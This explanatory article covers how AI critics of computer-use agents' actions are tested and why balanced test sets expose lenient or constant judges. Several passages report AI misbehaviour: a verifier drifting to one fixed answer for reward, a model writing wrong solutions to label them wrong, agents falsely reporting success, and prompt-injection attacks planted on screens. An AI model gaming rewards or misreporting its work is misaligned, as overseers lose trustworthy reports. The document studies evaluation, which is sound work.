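# Equal numbers of correct and incorrect cases in tests of action critics

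## What an action critic does and how it is tested

An action critic is an AI model that judges whether a single action by an AI agent is correct. The agent is another model that carries out tasks on a computer, phone or website by clicking, typing and scrolling. One bad click can ruin a long task, so researchers have begun to build critics to check individual steps. They test a critic by giving it a set of correct and incorrect actions and comparing its judgments with the known answers. The score depends partly on the critic and partly on how many actions of each kind the set contains.

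*Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a critic's response. A user tells an agent to rename an audio file to "my_audio". At the fifth step, the agent proposes clicking the Delete button. Before the phone carries out the click, the critic receives the agent's inputs (the instruction, the steps so far and the current screenshot) and the proposed click. It judges the click incorrect, warns that it could cause a needless loss, and suggests the Rename button.

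*GAIA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) states this formally. At step *t* the agent turns the screen *z*, the instruction *u* and the history *h* into an action *o*, which consists of a type, such as a click, and its details, such as the coordinates. The critic takes *z*, *u*, *h* and *o* and returns a judgment, "correct" or "wrong", with a probability. Many critics also write out their reasons, but tests usually score the judgment.

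The obvious use of a critic is to stop a bad step before it runs. Wanyan and colleagues want steps judged beforehand because some, such as payments and deletions, cannot be undone. Systems differ in what follows a rejection. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) make the agent propose again, up to three times. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) also send the agent an explanation of the problem. A critic can also judge an action after it runs, by comparing the screens before and after. *VisCritic* (2026) recommends this as the default because the critic sees the real outcome instead of having to predict it, but by then the action may have done permanent damage, such as deleting a file. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses one critic of each kind.

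An agent can also propose several actions for the same screen and leave the choice to the critic. In *GAIA*, the agent proposes eight, and the system runs the one that the critic approves with the highest probability. If the critic approves none, the system runs the first.

The other main uses are in training. Wu and colleagues had two agents produce about 10,000 phone actions, let their critic judge them, and trained a further model on the part that the critic approved. Critics can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, compute the reward for one attempt as

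*R* = *S* + (2/*N*) × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ),

where *S* is a score for the whole attempt, *N* is the number of steps and each *s* is the score of one step. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a critic that scores each action on two things, how well the agent executed it and whether it helped with the current subgoal.

Much of the research on judging agents concerns the trajectory, the whole sequence of screens and actions in one attempt at a task. A trajectory judge only has to determine whether the agent accomplished the task; *OSReward* (2026) and *VeriCUA* (2026) are recent examples. That verdict can easily differ from a verdict on a single action. An agent may open the wrong menu, back out and still finish the task, or it may take nine correct actions and then fail by saving the file under the wrong name.

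*CUARewardBench* (2025), a test with both kinds of label, includes bad actions from successful attempts and good actions from failed ones for this reason. It defines a correct action through the chance of eventual success:

- correct, if success is more likely after the action than before it;
- incorrect, if success is less likely;
- redundant, if the chance stays the same.

Nobody can read these probabilities off a screen, so in practice the definition guides a human annotator's estimate.

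### What a test case contains, and who labels it

A test case for an action critic is one such moment in a task. In *OSGuard* (2026), a test of safety checks for agents, each case holds the instruction, the state of the screen just before the action, the candidate action and a label from human annotators. The critic receives everything except the label. It gets the screen as both a screenshot and an accessibility tree, the structured list of on-screen elements that screen readers use. OS-Critic Bench, which Wu and colleagues built, also gives the critic the history of earlier steps.

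The hard part is labeling each proposed action as correct or incorrect. This is easier if somebody has already done the task while software recorded every action, because a proposed action can then be labeled correct if it matches the recorded one and incorrect if it does not. Wang and colleagues label the training data for *GAIA* this way. A click counts as a match if it lands within 14% of the screen distance from the recorded click, a swipe if it goes in the same direction, and typed text if it is the same after normalization.

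A screen often offers more than one right action. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, imagine an agent that has to buy a black sweater. "Buy Now" is the best click. "Add to Cart" also works but takes an extra step. The cart icon looks relevant but is wrong, and "Back" has nothing to do with the purchase. If the person in the recording clicked "Buy Now", labeling actions by whether they match the recording would make "Add to Cart" an error, and a critic that correctly approved it would be marked wrong. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, call this problem partial verifiability, meaning that a match is decent evidence that an action is right but a mismatch is weak evidence that it is wrong.

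One remedy is to list several acceptable actions for a step, as *OpenCUA* (2025) did by hand for its test AgentNetBench. *COGENT* (2026), which evaluates agents on tasks from the same source, can therefore report agreement with any acceptable action separately from agreement with what the person did. The other remedy is to have people judge each proposed action on its merits. In the test by Wu and colleagues, experts accepted an action that departed from the recording as long as it was a valid step towards the goal.

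I think most people in the field would agree that human labels are better, but they are slow to make and sometimes uncertain. Ning and colleagues had three annotators label each step and took the majority view. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators needed between 5 and 20 hours per task. Two people working independently almost always agreed on which subgoal a step served (a kappa of 0.987, using Cohen's version for two raters) and somewhat less often on whether the step made progress (0.869). The paper's example of an unclear case is an edit that adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug, which could defensibly be labeled either way.

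Some of the doubt comes from the standard for a correct action, which differs between papers. Ning and colleagues count an action as right even if it is inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful, provided it is a genuine attempt at the user's goal and does no unauthorized harm. Wanyan and colleagues expect more from a critic. In one of their examples, an agent tries to turn on Bluetooth through the Settings app, and the critic sends it to the control center because that route is shorter. Ning and colleagues' standard would accept the agent's original step. *CUARewardBench* mostly avoids the question by leaving out redundant actions, on the grounds that they do little harm and annotators cannot identify them reliably.

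### Why incorrect cases are scarce

Correct actions are easy to collect because most public datasets consist of expert demonstrations, as both Wu and colleagues and *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) note, and experts rarely click the wrong thing.

Errors are hard to collect from agents' failed attempts because the failure does not show which step was wrong. If an agent takes 30 steps and ends up with the wrong file, the step that caused the failure could be the third or the twenty-ninth, and most of the others may have been fine. Labeling all 30 incorrect would be a mistake, as would labeling every step of a successful attempt correct, since agents that succeed often take useless steps. Somebody has to go through the steps one at a time, and few of them turn out to be errors. Wan and colleagues had people label every step that agents took in 278 tasks, chosen because the outcome was hard to judge. Only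 about 500 of the roughly 5,000 labels marked an error.

Researchers who need more incorrect actions than that have to produce them. Their methods vary a good deal:

- Wanyan and colleagues showed recorded screens to openly available models, collected the actions these proposed, and kept the ones that failed a rule-based check. GPT-4o then screened the labels, and people annotated the test portion by hand.
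- Wu and colleagues, for their training data, altered correct actions by rule. They put the typing before the click that activates the text field, for instance, or ended the task too early, or moved a click to another element.
- Ning and colleagues took harmless attempts and spliced in a plausible deviation, such as the deletion of a file. They also ran agents on tasks with malicious instructions planted on the screen and kept the attempts in which the attack worked.

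Such errors may not resemble the ones that agents make on their own, which is why Wang and colleagues in *GAIA* object to simple heuristics such as random click positions. More importantly, a test assembled this way has no natural proportion of incorrect actions. Its builders decide how many to include, and their choice may have little to do with how often agents err.

### The measures, worked on 20 cases

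Take a test of 20 cases. In 15 the action is correct (positive cases) and in 5 it is incorrect (negative cases). The share of positive cases, here 75%, is the base rate. Suppose that a critic gives these answers:

| | Critic approves | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is correct | 12 true positives (TP) | 3 false negatives (FN) | 15 |
| Action is incorrect | 2 false positives (FP) | 3 true negatives (TN) | 5 |

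"True" and "false" refer to the critic's judgment, "positive" and "negative" to the answer it gave. Approval of the Delete click would have been a false positive. All the usual measures come from these four counts:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all judgments that are right | (TP + TN) / all cases | 15/20 = 75% |
| Precision | share of approved actions that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 12/14 = 85.7% |
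| Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) | share of correct actions that the critic approves | TP / (TP + FN) | 12/15 = 80% |
| True negative rate (TNR) | share of incorrect actions that the critic rejects | TN / (TN + FP) | 3/5 = 60% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 24/29 = 82.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of TPR and TNR | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | (80% + 60%) / 2 = 70% |

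Accuracy weights every case equally, so each of the 20 judgments counts for 5 percentage points. Balanced accuracy weights the two classes equally, whatever their size, so each of the 5 incorrect actions counts for 10 points and each of the 15 correct actions for about 3.3.

F1 does not include true negatives. If the test gains 80 more incorrect actions and the critic rejects them all, accuracy rises from 75% to 95% and the TNR from 60% to 97.6%, but F1 stays at 82.8%.

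Which measure matters most depends on the use. *CUARewardBench* prioritizes precision and its counterpart for rejections, the share of rejected actions that really are incorrect (3 of 6 here, or 50%). It argues that discarded training examples can be made up for by collecting more, but that unreliable rewards damage the training itself. For a critic that guards against deletions and payments, the TNR seems to matter more.

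F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive. Ning and colleagues and Wan and colleagues treat incorrect actions as positive because they want the critic to catch them. In the 20 cases above, precision then becomes 3/6, recall becomes 3/5, and F1 falls from 82.8% to 54.5%, although the critic's answers are the same. Accuracy and balanced accuracy stay at 75% and 70%.

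## How a judge that always gives the same answer scores well

Suppose a critic approves all 20 actions in the example above without looking at them. It is right about the 15 correct actions and wrong about the other 5, so its accuracy is 75%, the same as the critic that examined each action. Its F1 is 30/35, or 85.7%, which is higher than the real critic's 82.8%. Balanced accuracy ranks the two correctly, with 50% for the critic that approves everything and 70% for the real one.

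### What a constant answer earns

A critic that gives the same answer to every case is a constant judge, and its scores depend only on the base rate, *p*. In a test of *N* cases, an always-yes judge produces *pN* true positives and (1 − *p*)*N* false positives. It rejects nothing, so there are no true or false negatives. Put into the formulas, these counts give:

- accuracy = *pN*/*N* = *p*
- precision = *pN*/*N* = *p*
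- F1 = 2*pN* / (2*pN* + (1 − *p*)*N*) = 2*p*/(1 + *p*)
- balanced accuracy = (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%

A judge that always answers no has an accuracy of 1 − *p* and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Its F1 is 0 because it has no true positives, and its precision is undefined because it approves nothing.

| Base rate *p* | Always-yes: accuracy and precision | Always-yes: F1 | Always-no: accuracy | Always-no: F1 | Either: balanced accuracy |
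|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 66.7% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 94.7% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 97.4% | 5% | 0% | 50% |

The middle row is realistic: an always-yes judge would be about 90% accurate on the steps that Wan and colleagues had people label.

Always-yes (first row) has an F1 of 66.7% even with equal numbers of correct and incorrect cases, so a critic with an F1 of 65% on a balanced test does worse on this measure than one that answers yes every time. If incorrect actions count as the positive class, always-yes has an F1 of 0 and always-no has an F1 of 2(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*), which is 66.7% on a balanced test but only 18.2% at a base rate of 0.9.

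When most of the cases in a test are failures, a judge can score well by always answering "failed". *OSReward* includes a set of hard cases in which about 70% of the agents' attempts failed. The best of 27 judges, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 69.7% of these cases, about what it would have scored by always answering "failed".

### Judges that nearly always say yes

Few real judges are literally constant, and a count of their answers would expose one at once. A judge that merely leans towards yes is harder to spot, because it does reject some actions and can explain why. Its accuracy is

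accuracy = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × TNR,

so at a high base rate the TNR hardly counts. Take a lenient critic with a TPR of 98% and a TNR of 25%, and an even-handed one with 85% for both. On a balanced test the lenient critic gets 61.5% and the even-handed one 85%. At a base rate of 0.9 the lenient critic gets 90.7%, while the other stays at 85% and so falls below always-yes. The order flips at a base rate of about 0.82.

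In 1,000 steps with 100 errors, the lenient critic lets 75 errors through, while the even-handed critic lets through 15. The even-handed critic also rejects 135 correct actions, compared with the lenient critic's 18. That is a real drawback, but a needless retry usually does less harm than an error such as a deleted file.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this leaning in 14 language models. Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and all 14 then judged every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of the models, so the judges' verdicts could be checked against those labels. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

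Human labelers marked 5,520 of 5,973 items as valid, so a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 92.4%. A typical judge, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, would get 90.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR of the 14 judges (53.5%) and the lowest TPR (83.8%), which gives an accuracy of about 81.5%. (These calculations leave out the roughly 10% of judgments that came back in an unusable format.) The judge that caught the largest share of errors therefore has a much lower accuracy than one that catches none. Balanced accuracy is about 69% for Gemini, about 60% for the typical judge and 50% for the one that approves everything.

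Jain and colleagues tested several ways to correct for the judges' tendency to accept feedback when estimating what share of each model's feedback was valid. A single judge's estimate could be off by as much as 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of the 14 judges cut the largest error to 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired most of the unusable answers. The majority vote still rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the judges make. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges.

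A "minority veto", which marked an item invalid if any four judges rejected it, raised the TNR to 30.9% with a TPR of 95.5% and reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. Choosing four as the threshold required human labels.

The most accurate remedy was a regression. If a share *g* of a model's feedback is valid, a judge should approve

*g* × TPR + (1 − *g*) × (1 − TNR)

of it. The researchers fitted *g* for every model and the two rates for every judge, using human labels for some of the models as an anchor. With five labeled models the largest error on the sixth was 1.2 points. With none it was 15.8.

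For example, if a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% approves 92% of a batch, solving for *g* gives 0.17/0.21, so only about 81% of the batch is valid. This correction estimates the overall share of valid cases but doesn't change the individual verdicts. It could help estimate how often an agent errs, but it wouldn't help a critic that has to stop a particular click.

The judges in that experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest newer models favor one answer less. On the full set of attempts in *OSReward*, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of the successes and rejected 88.9% of the failures. Weaker models can still give nearly the same answer every time. On the hard cases, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.8% of the successes and rejected 1.5% of the failures. These figures are for judging whole attempts, and the next section gives figures for action critics.

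### Reading a published score

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* reports typical results from comparing its critics' verdicts with those of human experts on 200 random steps from agents' attempts. The critic that judges an action after it runs agreed with the experts on 90.6% of steps and had an F1 of 90.4%. The critic that judges an action before it runs scored 88.7% on both measures.

Whether 90.6% is a good score depends on what a judge that always gives the same answer would have scored, and the paper does not state how many of the 200 steps were correct. If 90% were correct, a judge that always said yes would have done about as well.

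However, the published accuracy of 90.6% and F1 of 90.4% narrow down the base rate. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the number of true positives and "errors" covers both kinds of wrong verdict. The errors are 9.4% of the steps, so an F1 of 90.4% requires true positives to be about 44% of the steps. The correct steps are the true positives plus the false negatives, and the false negatives are at most 9.4% of the steps, so the base rate is between 44% and 54%. An always-yes judge would have been right on that same share of the steps, far below the critic's 90.6%.

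This inference assumes that the F1 is for correct actions. An F1 averaged over both classes, weighted by their size, would be close to the agreement figure at almost any base rate, and the inference would fail. Also, 90.6% of 200 steps is 181.2, which is not a whole number, so the figure may be an average over several annotators.

The same paper compares two judges of whole attempts on 500 attempts. WebJudge agreed with the experts on 90.0% of them and had an F1 of about 77%. ZeroGUI agreed on 76.6% and had an F1 of 66.5%. An average of the F1 scores for successes and failures, weighted by class size, could not fall 13 points below an agreement of 90%, which suggests that the paper does not use one. If F1 is for successes, only a success rate of 23% to 27% fits both judges. A judge that always answered "failed" would then have agreed with the experts on 73% to 77% of attempts, which is about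 the same as ZeroGUI's 76.6%.

### Why models lean towards approval

The evidence does not settle which of several explanations is right. One is that models default to "correct" when uncertain. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models mark answers to trivia questions against a list of accepted answers. For each judge, they estimated the probability *P*c that it gives the right verdict and the probability *P*+ that it answers "correct" in the remaining cases. A judge with no leaning would have a *P*+ of 0.5. The estimates were 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, but JudgeLM 7B, a small model built for judging, favoured "incorrect", with a *P*+ of 0.19.

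In this model the TNR is *P*c + (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*+). For Llama 2 70B, with a *P*c of 0.66, that gives about 66%, while the TPR is nearly 100%. Almost all of the gap between the two rates comes from the third of cases where the judge is uncertain. This would explain why better judges, which are uncertain less often, are less biased toward answering yes, but it doesn't explain why judges answer yes when they are uncertain.

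*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 model settings on about 1,300 attempts at web and desktop tasks. Every setting was better at approving successes than at rejecting failures. The TNR ranged from 34% for Gemini 2.5 Lite to 78% for GPT-5, and the judges often wrote reasoning that justified a flawed attempt. The researchers suggest two causes in how models are trained. Pretraining may leave a model with knowledge it cannot readily apply, and training on human ratings may teach it to confuse what is true with what pleases people.

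Their remedy gives some support to the first idea. The model first sees only the task and the opening screen, and describes what success would look like. It then judges the attempt against that description. This raised the TNR in all 14 settings, by between 8 and 25 points, usually for a small loss in TPR. So the models had relevant knowledge that they were not using. The experiment cannot show whether pretraining or human ratings are to blame.

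The allowed answers mattered too. On the web tasks, one judge caught 47% of failures when it could answer "partial success" (which counted as a failure) and 36% when it had to choose between success and failure. Most action critics have to make this two-way choice.

*OSReward* attributes the leaning to the agent's own account of its work. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, about three times as many as any change to the screenshots did, and an agent that wrongly reports success easily misleads a judge that relies on this text. This can only be part of the explanation, because Andrade and colleagues found the leaning in judges that never saw the agent's own text. Removing the text is also a poor remedy, because it lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average.

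The prompt can also bias a judge toward one verdict. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, four worked examples before it judged answers to questions about videos. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. When three of the four examples had the verdict "yes", the model accepted 86%, and its TNR, calculated from the published counts, was 24%. When three of the four had the verdict "no", it accepted 58% and its TNR was 62%.

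The researchers explain this by saying that the model already leans towards yes, so examples of "no" must first cancel that leaning. Their own data fit this poorly, because with two examples of each kind the model made 40 false approvals and 42 false rejections, which shows no leaning towards yes. They also had only one set of examples for each unequal mix. The jump is still large enough to take seriously, and they recommend equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples in a judge's prompt.

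Giving a judge examples can also make it less lenient. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), a test of models that judge computer-generated charts, four examples raised the TNR of Gemini 3 Pro from 64.0% to 84.3% and that of GPT-5.2 from 69.6% to 82.5%. LLaVA-Critic-R1, a model trained as a critic, stayed at about 32%.

### Learning the shortcut in training

A model that leans towards yes gains accuracy by accident when a test has more correct cases than incorrect ones. Training can also teach a model to always give the same answer. In reinforcement learning, a critic typically earns a reward for each right verdict, so its average reward is its accuracy on the training cases. A critic that always gives the more common answer therefore earns an average reward equal to that answer's share of the cases.

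Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, saw this happen with a model that checks solutions to mathematics problems. About 75% of the solutions in its training data were wrong, so the model could get three quarters of the possible reward by always answering "False", and it soon drifted towards doing so. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed the problem. A test with the same 75% share of wrong solutions would have hidden the fault, because a model that always answers "False" is 75% accurate on it. Errors are rare in expert demonstrations, so an action critic trained on them could get most of the reward by approving every action.

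Researchers can change the reward instead of the data. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, gave a reward of 0.35/*p* for approving a correct solution and 0.35/(1 − *p*) for rejecting an incorrect one, where *p* is the share of solutions that are correct. A judge that always approves then averages *p* × 0.35/*p* = 0.35, and one that always rejects averages the same, so neither gains from the imbalance. On a balanced test of critiques, a model scored 74.9% when trained on the unequal data, 77.4% with the changed reward, and 78.6% when trained on equal numbers. The equal numbers may not account for all of the last gain, because that method also dropped every question on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong.

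In one version of the experiment, the model judged solutions it had written itself, and only the judging earned a reward. It began to write wrong solutions, which is easy, and to label them all wrong. Training on a fixed set of solutions prepared in advance worked much better.

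## The case for equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions

The simplest remedy is a balanced test, with equal or nearly equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions. Plain accuracy then equals balanced accuracy, so a lenient critic cannot make up for missed errors by approving many correct actions.

The practice of using equal numbers of correct and incorrect cases is older than action critics. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a test of whether image models report objects that are not there. The test had six questions for each of 500 photographs, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", with three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. Besides accuracy and F1, the paper reported the yes-rate, the share of questions that a model answered with "yes". In the two harder versions of the test,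 a model called MultiModal-GPT had a yes-rate of 100%, an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%, the same scores that any judge would get by always answering "yes". POPE is still in use, and *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) argues that its scores also depend on how the tester extracts the yes or no from a model's output.

### Two balanced tests of critics

Wu and colleagues built OS-Critic Bench in 2025, partly because they thought that general-purpose models had a "strong acceptance bias" as critics. The test has 738 cases: 438 from phones, 152 from desktop computers and 148 from websites. The tasks and screenshots come from existing collections, such as AndroidControl for phones and AgentNetBench for desktops. For each screenshot, a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, proposed one action, and human experts labeled it. The errors therefore come from a real agent, unlike the rule-generated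 errors in the team's training data.

The researchers chose this model for its "balanced accuracy in practice". Presumably they mean that it is right about as often as it is wrong, which would let them get equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions without discarding many cases.

They then enforced a 1:1 ratio between correct and incorrect actions, in order to "mitigate distributional biases and discourage trivial hacks". They do not spell out the hacks, but a constant answer is the obvious one. (They also matched the mix of clicks, swipes and other actions to real usage, which is a separate decision.)

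*CUARewardBench* is nearly balanced, with 182 good and 164 bad actions, and 139 successful and 133 failed trajectories. A judge that always answers yes would be right on 52.6% of the actions and 51.1% of the trajectories. The trajectories come from seven agents working on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. The agents' success rates ranged from 25.9% to 50.8%, so a random sample of their attempts would probably have contained more failures than successes. For trajectories, the equal split mainly keeps a judge that always answers "failed" from scoring well.

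The builders also controlled the difficulty by dropping tasks that no agent solved and tasks that at least eight of their ten agent set-ups solved. In the remaining attempts, annotators labeled only key actions, which are either good actions that greatly improve the chance of success but aren't obvious, or bad actions that do a lot of damage but look reasonable. A judge that approves whatever looks natural should do badly on both kinds.

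Tests of whole attempts have continued the practice. The one in *OS-Themis* (2026) has 700 successes and 709 failures.

### What the equal split brings out

Wu and colleagues published an accuracy and an F1 for each of 13 models on OS-Critic Bench, but no true positive or true negative rates. Those two scores are enough to recover the rates, on the assumption that the 1:1 rule produced exactly 369 cases of each kind. GPT-5 was right on 68.16% of the 738 cases, which is 503 right verdicts and 235 errors. Solved for the number of true positives, the F1 formula gives

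TP = F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1)) = 0.6794 × 235 / (2 × 0.3206) = 249.

The other 254 right verdicts must be true negatives, so GPT-5 approved 249 of 369 correct actions (67.5%) and rejected 254 of 369 incorrect ones (68.8%).

For each of the 13 models, the same steps give a number of true positives within 0.05 of a whole number. This would be very unlikely if the published F1 were an average over both classes, so it is almost certainly the F1 for correct actions.

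The next table gives the results for eight of the models. The first two columns of figures are the published scores, and the other three are calculated from them. The last column is the accuracy each critic would have if 90% of the actions were correct and its two rates stayed the same.

| Critic | Accuracy | F1 | TPR | TNR | Accuracy at 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 67.9% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
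| OS-Oracle-7B | 68.0% | 72.8% | 85.6% | 50.4% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 70.2% | 76.2% | 59.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 67.4% | 78.0% | 46.3% | 74.9% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | 68.8% | 89.2% | 29.8% | 83.2% |
| ScaleCUA-32B | 50.9% | 64.1% | 87.5% | 14.4% | 80.2% |
| SE-WSM-7B | 48.9% | 16.8% | 10.3% | 87.5% | 18.0% |
| Always yes | 50.0% | 66.7% | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |

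OS-Oracle-7B is the team's own critic, and GUI-Critic-R1 is the critic that Wanyan and colleagues trained. ScaleCUA-32B is an agent model used as a critic, and SE-WSM-7B is a judge whose training data covered only 43 tasks in the Chrome browser. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025.

ScaleCUA-32B approves nearly every action, while SE-WSM-7B rejects nearly every one. Neither distinguishes correct actions from incorrect ones much better than chance, and both score about 50% on the balanced test. If 90% of the cases were correct, ScaleCUA-32B would score 80% and GPT-5 only 68%, although ScaleCUA-32B approves 316 of the 369 incorrect actions and GPT-5 approves 115. A critic that approved every action would score 90%.

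GPT-5, which has the highest accuracy of the 13 on the balanced test, would drop to tenth, just behind ScaleCUA-7B, whose 45.9% accuracy on the balanced test is worse than guessing. ScaleCUA-32B, a larger model in the same family, overtakes GPT-5 once about 73% of the actions are correct.

This reversal holds even if the split is not exactly equal. The critics' published scores imply that the test contains between 349 and 415 correct actions, and ScaleCUA-32B overtakes GPT-5 at a base rate of 90% for any number in that range.

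A misleading score can also misdirect a critic's development. Wu and colleagues trained OS-Oracle-7B in two stages, first on examples of good critiques and then with reinforcement learning. After the first stage it was lenient, with a TPR of 92.4% and a TNR of 33.9%. After the second, it approved 25 fewer correct actions and rejected 61 more incorrect ones, which raised its accuracy on the balanced test from 63.1% to 68.0%. If 90% of the cases had been correct, accuracy would have fallen from 86.6% to 82.1%. A team relying on that figure might well have kept the earlier version, which misses many more errors.

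The second stage might still be a bad choice for some uses, since it also makes the critic reject more correct actions. Whether it is depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Testing with a base rate of 90% correct actions builds in an unstated assumption about this, because it gives the correct actions nine times as much weight as the incorrect ones.

### The same pattern in *CUARewardBench*

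*CUARewardBench* reports both rates, as recall (TPR) and specificity (TNR), so they don't need to be reconstructed. Its results for single steps cover six general or agent models, each tested with two prompts. The "OpenCUA" prompt shows the judge the attempt up to the step in question, while the "SE-WSM" prompt shows it the whole attempt, including what happened after that step.

| Judge | OpenCUA prompt: TPR / TNR | Accuracy | SE-WSM prompt: TPR / TNR | Accuracy |
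|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.8% / 50.0% | 52.0% | 67.0% / 43.3% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 79.8% / 41.5% | 61.7% | 67.8% / 59.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.0% / 34.8% | 60.1% | 85.2% / 33.5% | 60.7% |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | 89.0% / 44.5% | 67.9% | 66.1% / 67.7% | 66.9% |
| GUI-OWL-7B | 67.0% / 59.1% | 63.3% | 86.8% / 26.2% | 58.1% |
| GUI-OWL-32B | 71.4% / 50.6% | 61.6% | 89.0% / 26.8% | 59.5% |

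In 11 of the 12 combinations, the judge is better at approving good actions than at rejecting bad ones, often by a wide margin. The judges are open models from 2025. The annotators picked bad actions that look reasonable, so the true negative rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary errors.

GLM-4.5V, the most instructive row, has a balanced accuracy of 66.8% with one prompt and 66.9% with the other. Judging by these figures, the second prompt made the model stricter but no better at telling good actions from bad. In a test with 90% good actions, the first prompt would have scored about 85% and the second about 66%, so a researcher could easily have concluded that the first prompt made the model a much better judge.

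*CUARewardBench* concludes that the SE-WSM prompt is the stricter of the two for judging steps. Its figures support this only for GLM-4.5V and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. For the other four models, the TNR falls and the TPR rises, so the prompt made them more lenient. Total accuracy barely shows this change, and for Qwen2.5-VL-72B it even rises slightly. This is a good reason to publish both rates even when the test is balanced.

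### More information from the same number of labels

A test with equal numbers also gives a more precise TNR than one with few incorrect actions, because the TNR is calculated only from those actions. GPT-5's TNR of 68.8% comes from 369 incorrect actions, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If 90% of the 738 cases had been correct, only 74 actions would have been incorrect, and the margin would have been about 11 points. It would then be hard to tell GPT-5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro by their TNRs, which are about 10 points apart.

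At a base rate of 90% correct actions, the experts would have had to label about 3,690 actions to get 369 incorrect ones. Balanced accuracy would correct for the unequal weights in a smaller test, but the score would still depend on those 74 incorrect actions. A balanced test saves less labeling than it seems to if its builders first have to label many actions to find the errors. They can avoid this by using an agent that is wrong about half the time, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B may have been.

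Even a balanced test of this size can't settle which of two closely matched critics is better. GPT-5 and OS-Oracle-7B are one case apart (503 correct verdicts against 502). The comparison may also favor OS-Oracle-7B, because its training data came from the same sources as the test (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*).

Supporters of a balanced test can accept that agents in real use do not get half of their steps wrong. The test measures the two rates as precisely as the number of labels allows, and anyone who knows how often a particular agent errs can reweight them, as in the last column of the first table. The same published test can therefore serve for an agent that errs on 30% of its steps and for one that errs on 3%, whereas accuracy at a single unequal mix applies only to that mix.

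However, the reweighting assumes that the two rates stay the same. Every error in OS-Critic Bench comes from one small model, and a stronger agent's mistakes may well be harder to spot. In that case the critic's TNR would be lower in use, and changing the weights would not correct for it.

### Where a balanced test can still mislead

An equal split makes accuracy a useful measure, but F1 remains misleading. A critic that approves every action still gets an F1 of 66.7%, and GPT-4o scored only slightly higher on OS-Critic Bench (67.4%), although it caught 171 errors. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent model, rejected only a quarter of the incorrect actions, yet its F1 is almost the same as GPT-5's (67.8% and 67.9%). Their accuracies differ by almost 11 points.

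F1 can rise when a critic gets worse. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 that GPT-4o had marked as wrong. Its F1 on OS-Critic Bench rose from 66.2% to 67.3%, while its accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.4%. This happened because the recovered TPR rose from 81.8% to 91.9%, while the recovered TNR fell from 34.7% to 19.0%. The model became more lenient even though its training set was balanced too. The researchers blame noise in GPT-4o's labels.

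HiViG, the critic that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026, shows how much this matters for a ranking. Added to the 13 earlier models, it comes third by F1 (71.4%) and ninth by accuracy (59.3%). It rejects only 1.9% of the correct actions, and its accuracy implies that it catches about 20% of the incorrect ones. The researchers say this leniency is deliberate, to avoid disturbing an agent that is on the right track. That may be a sensible choice, but the F1 makes HiViG look good at judging both correct and incorrect actions.

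The yes-rate that Li and colleagues reported for POPE would be a more useful companion to accuracy. On a balanced test, the two together give both rates:

- TPR = accuracy + yes-rate − 50%
- TNR = accuracy − yes-rate + 50%

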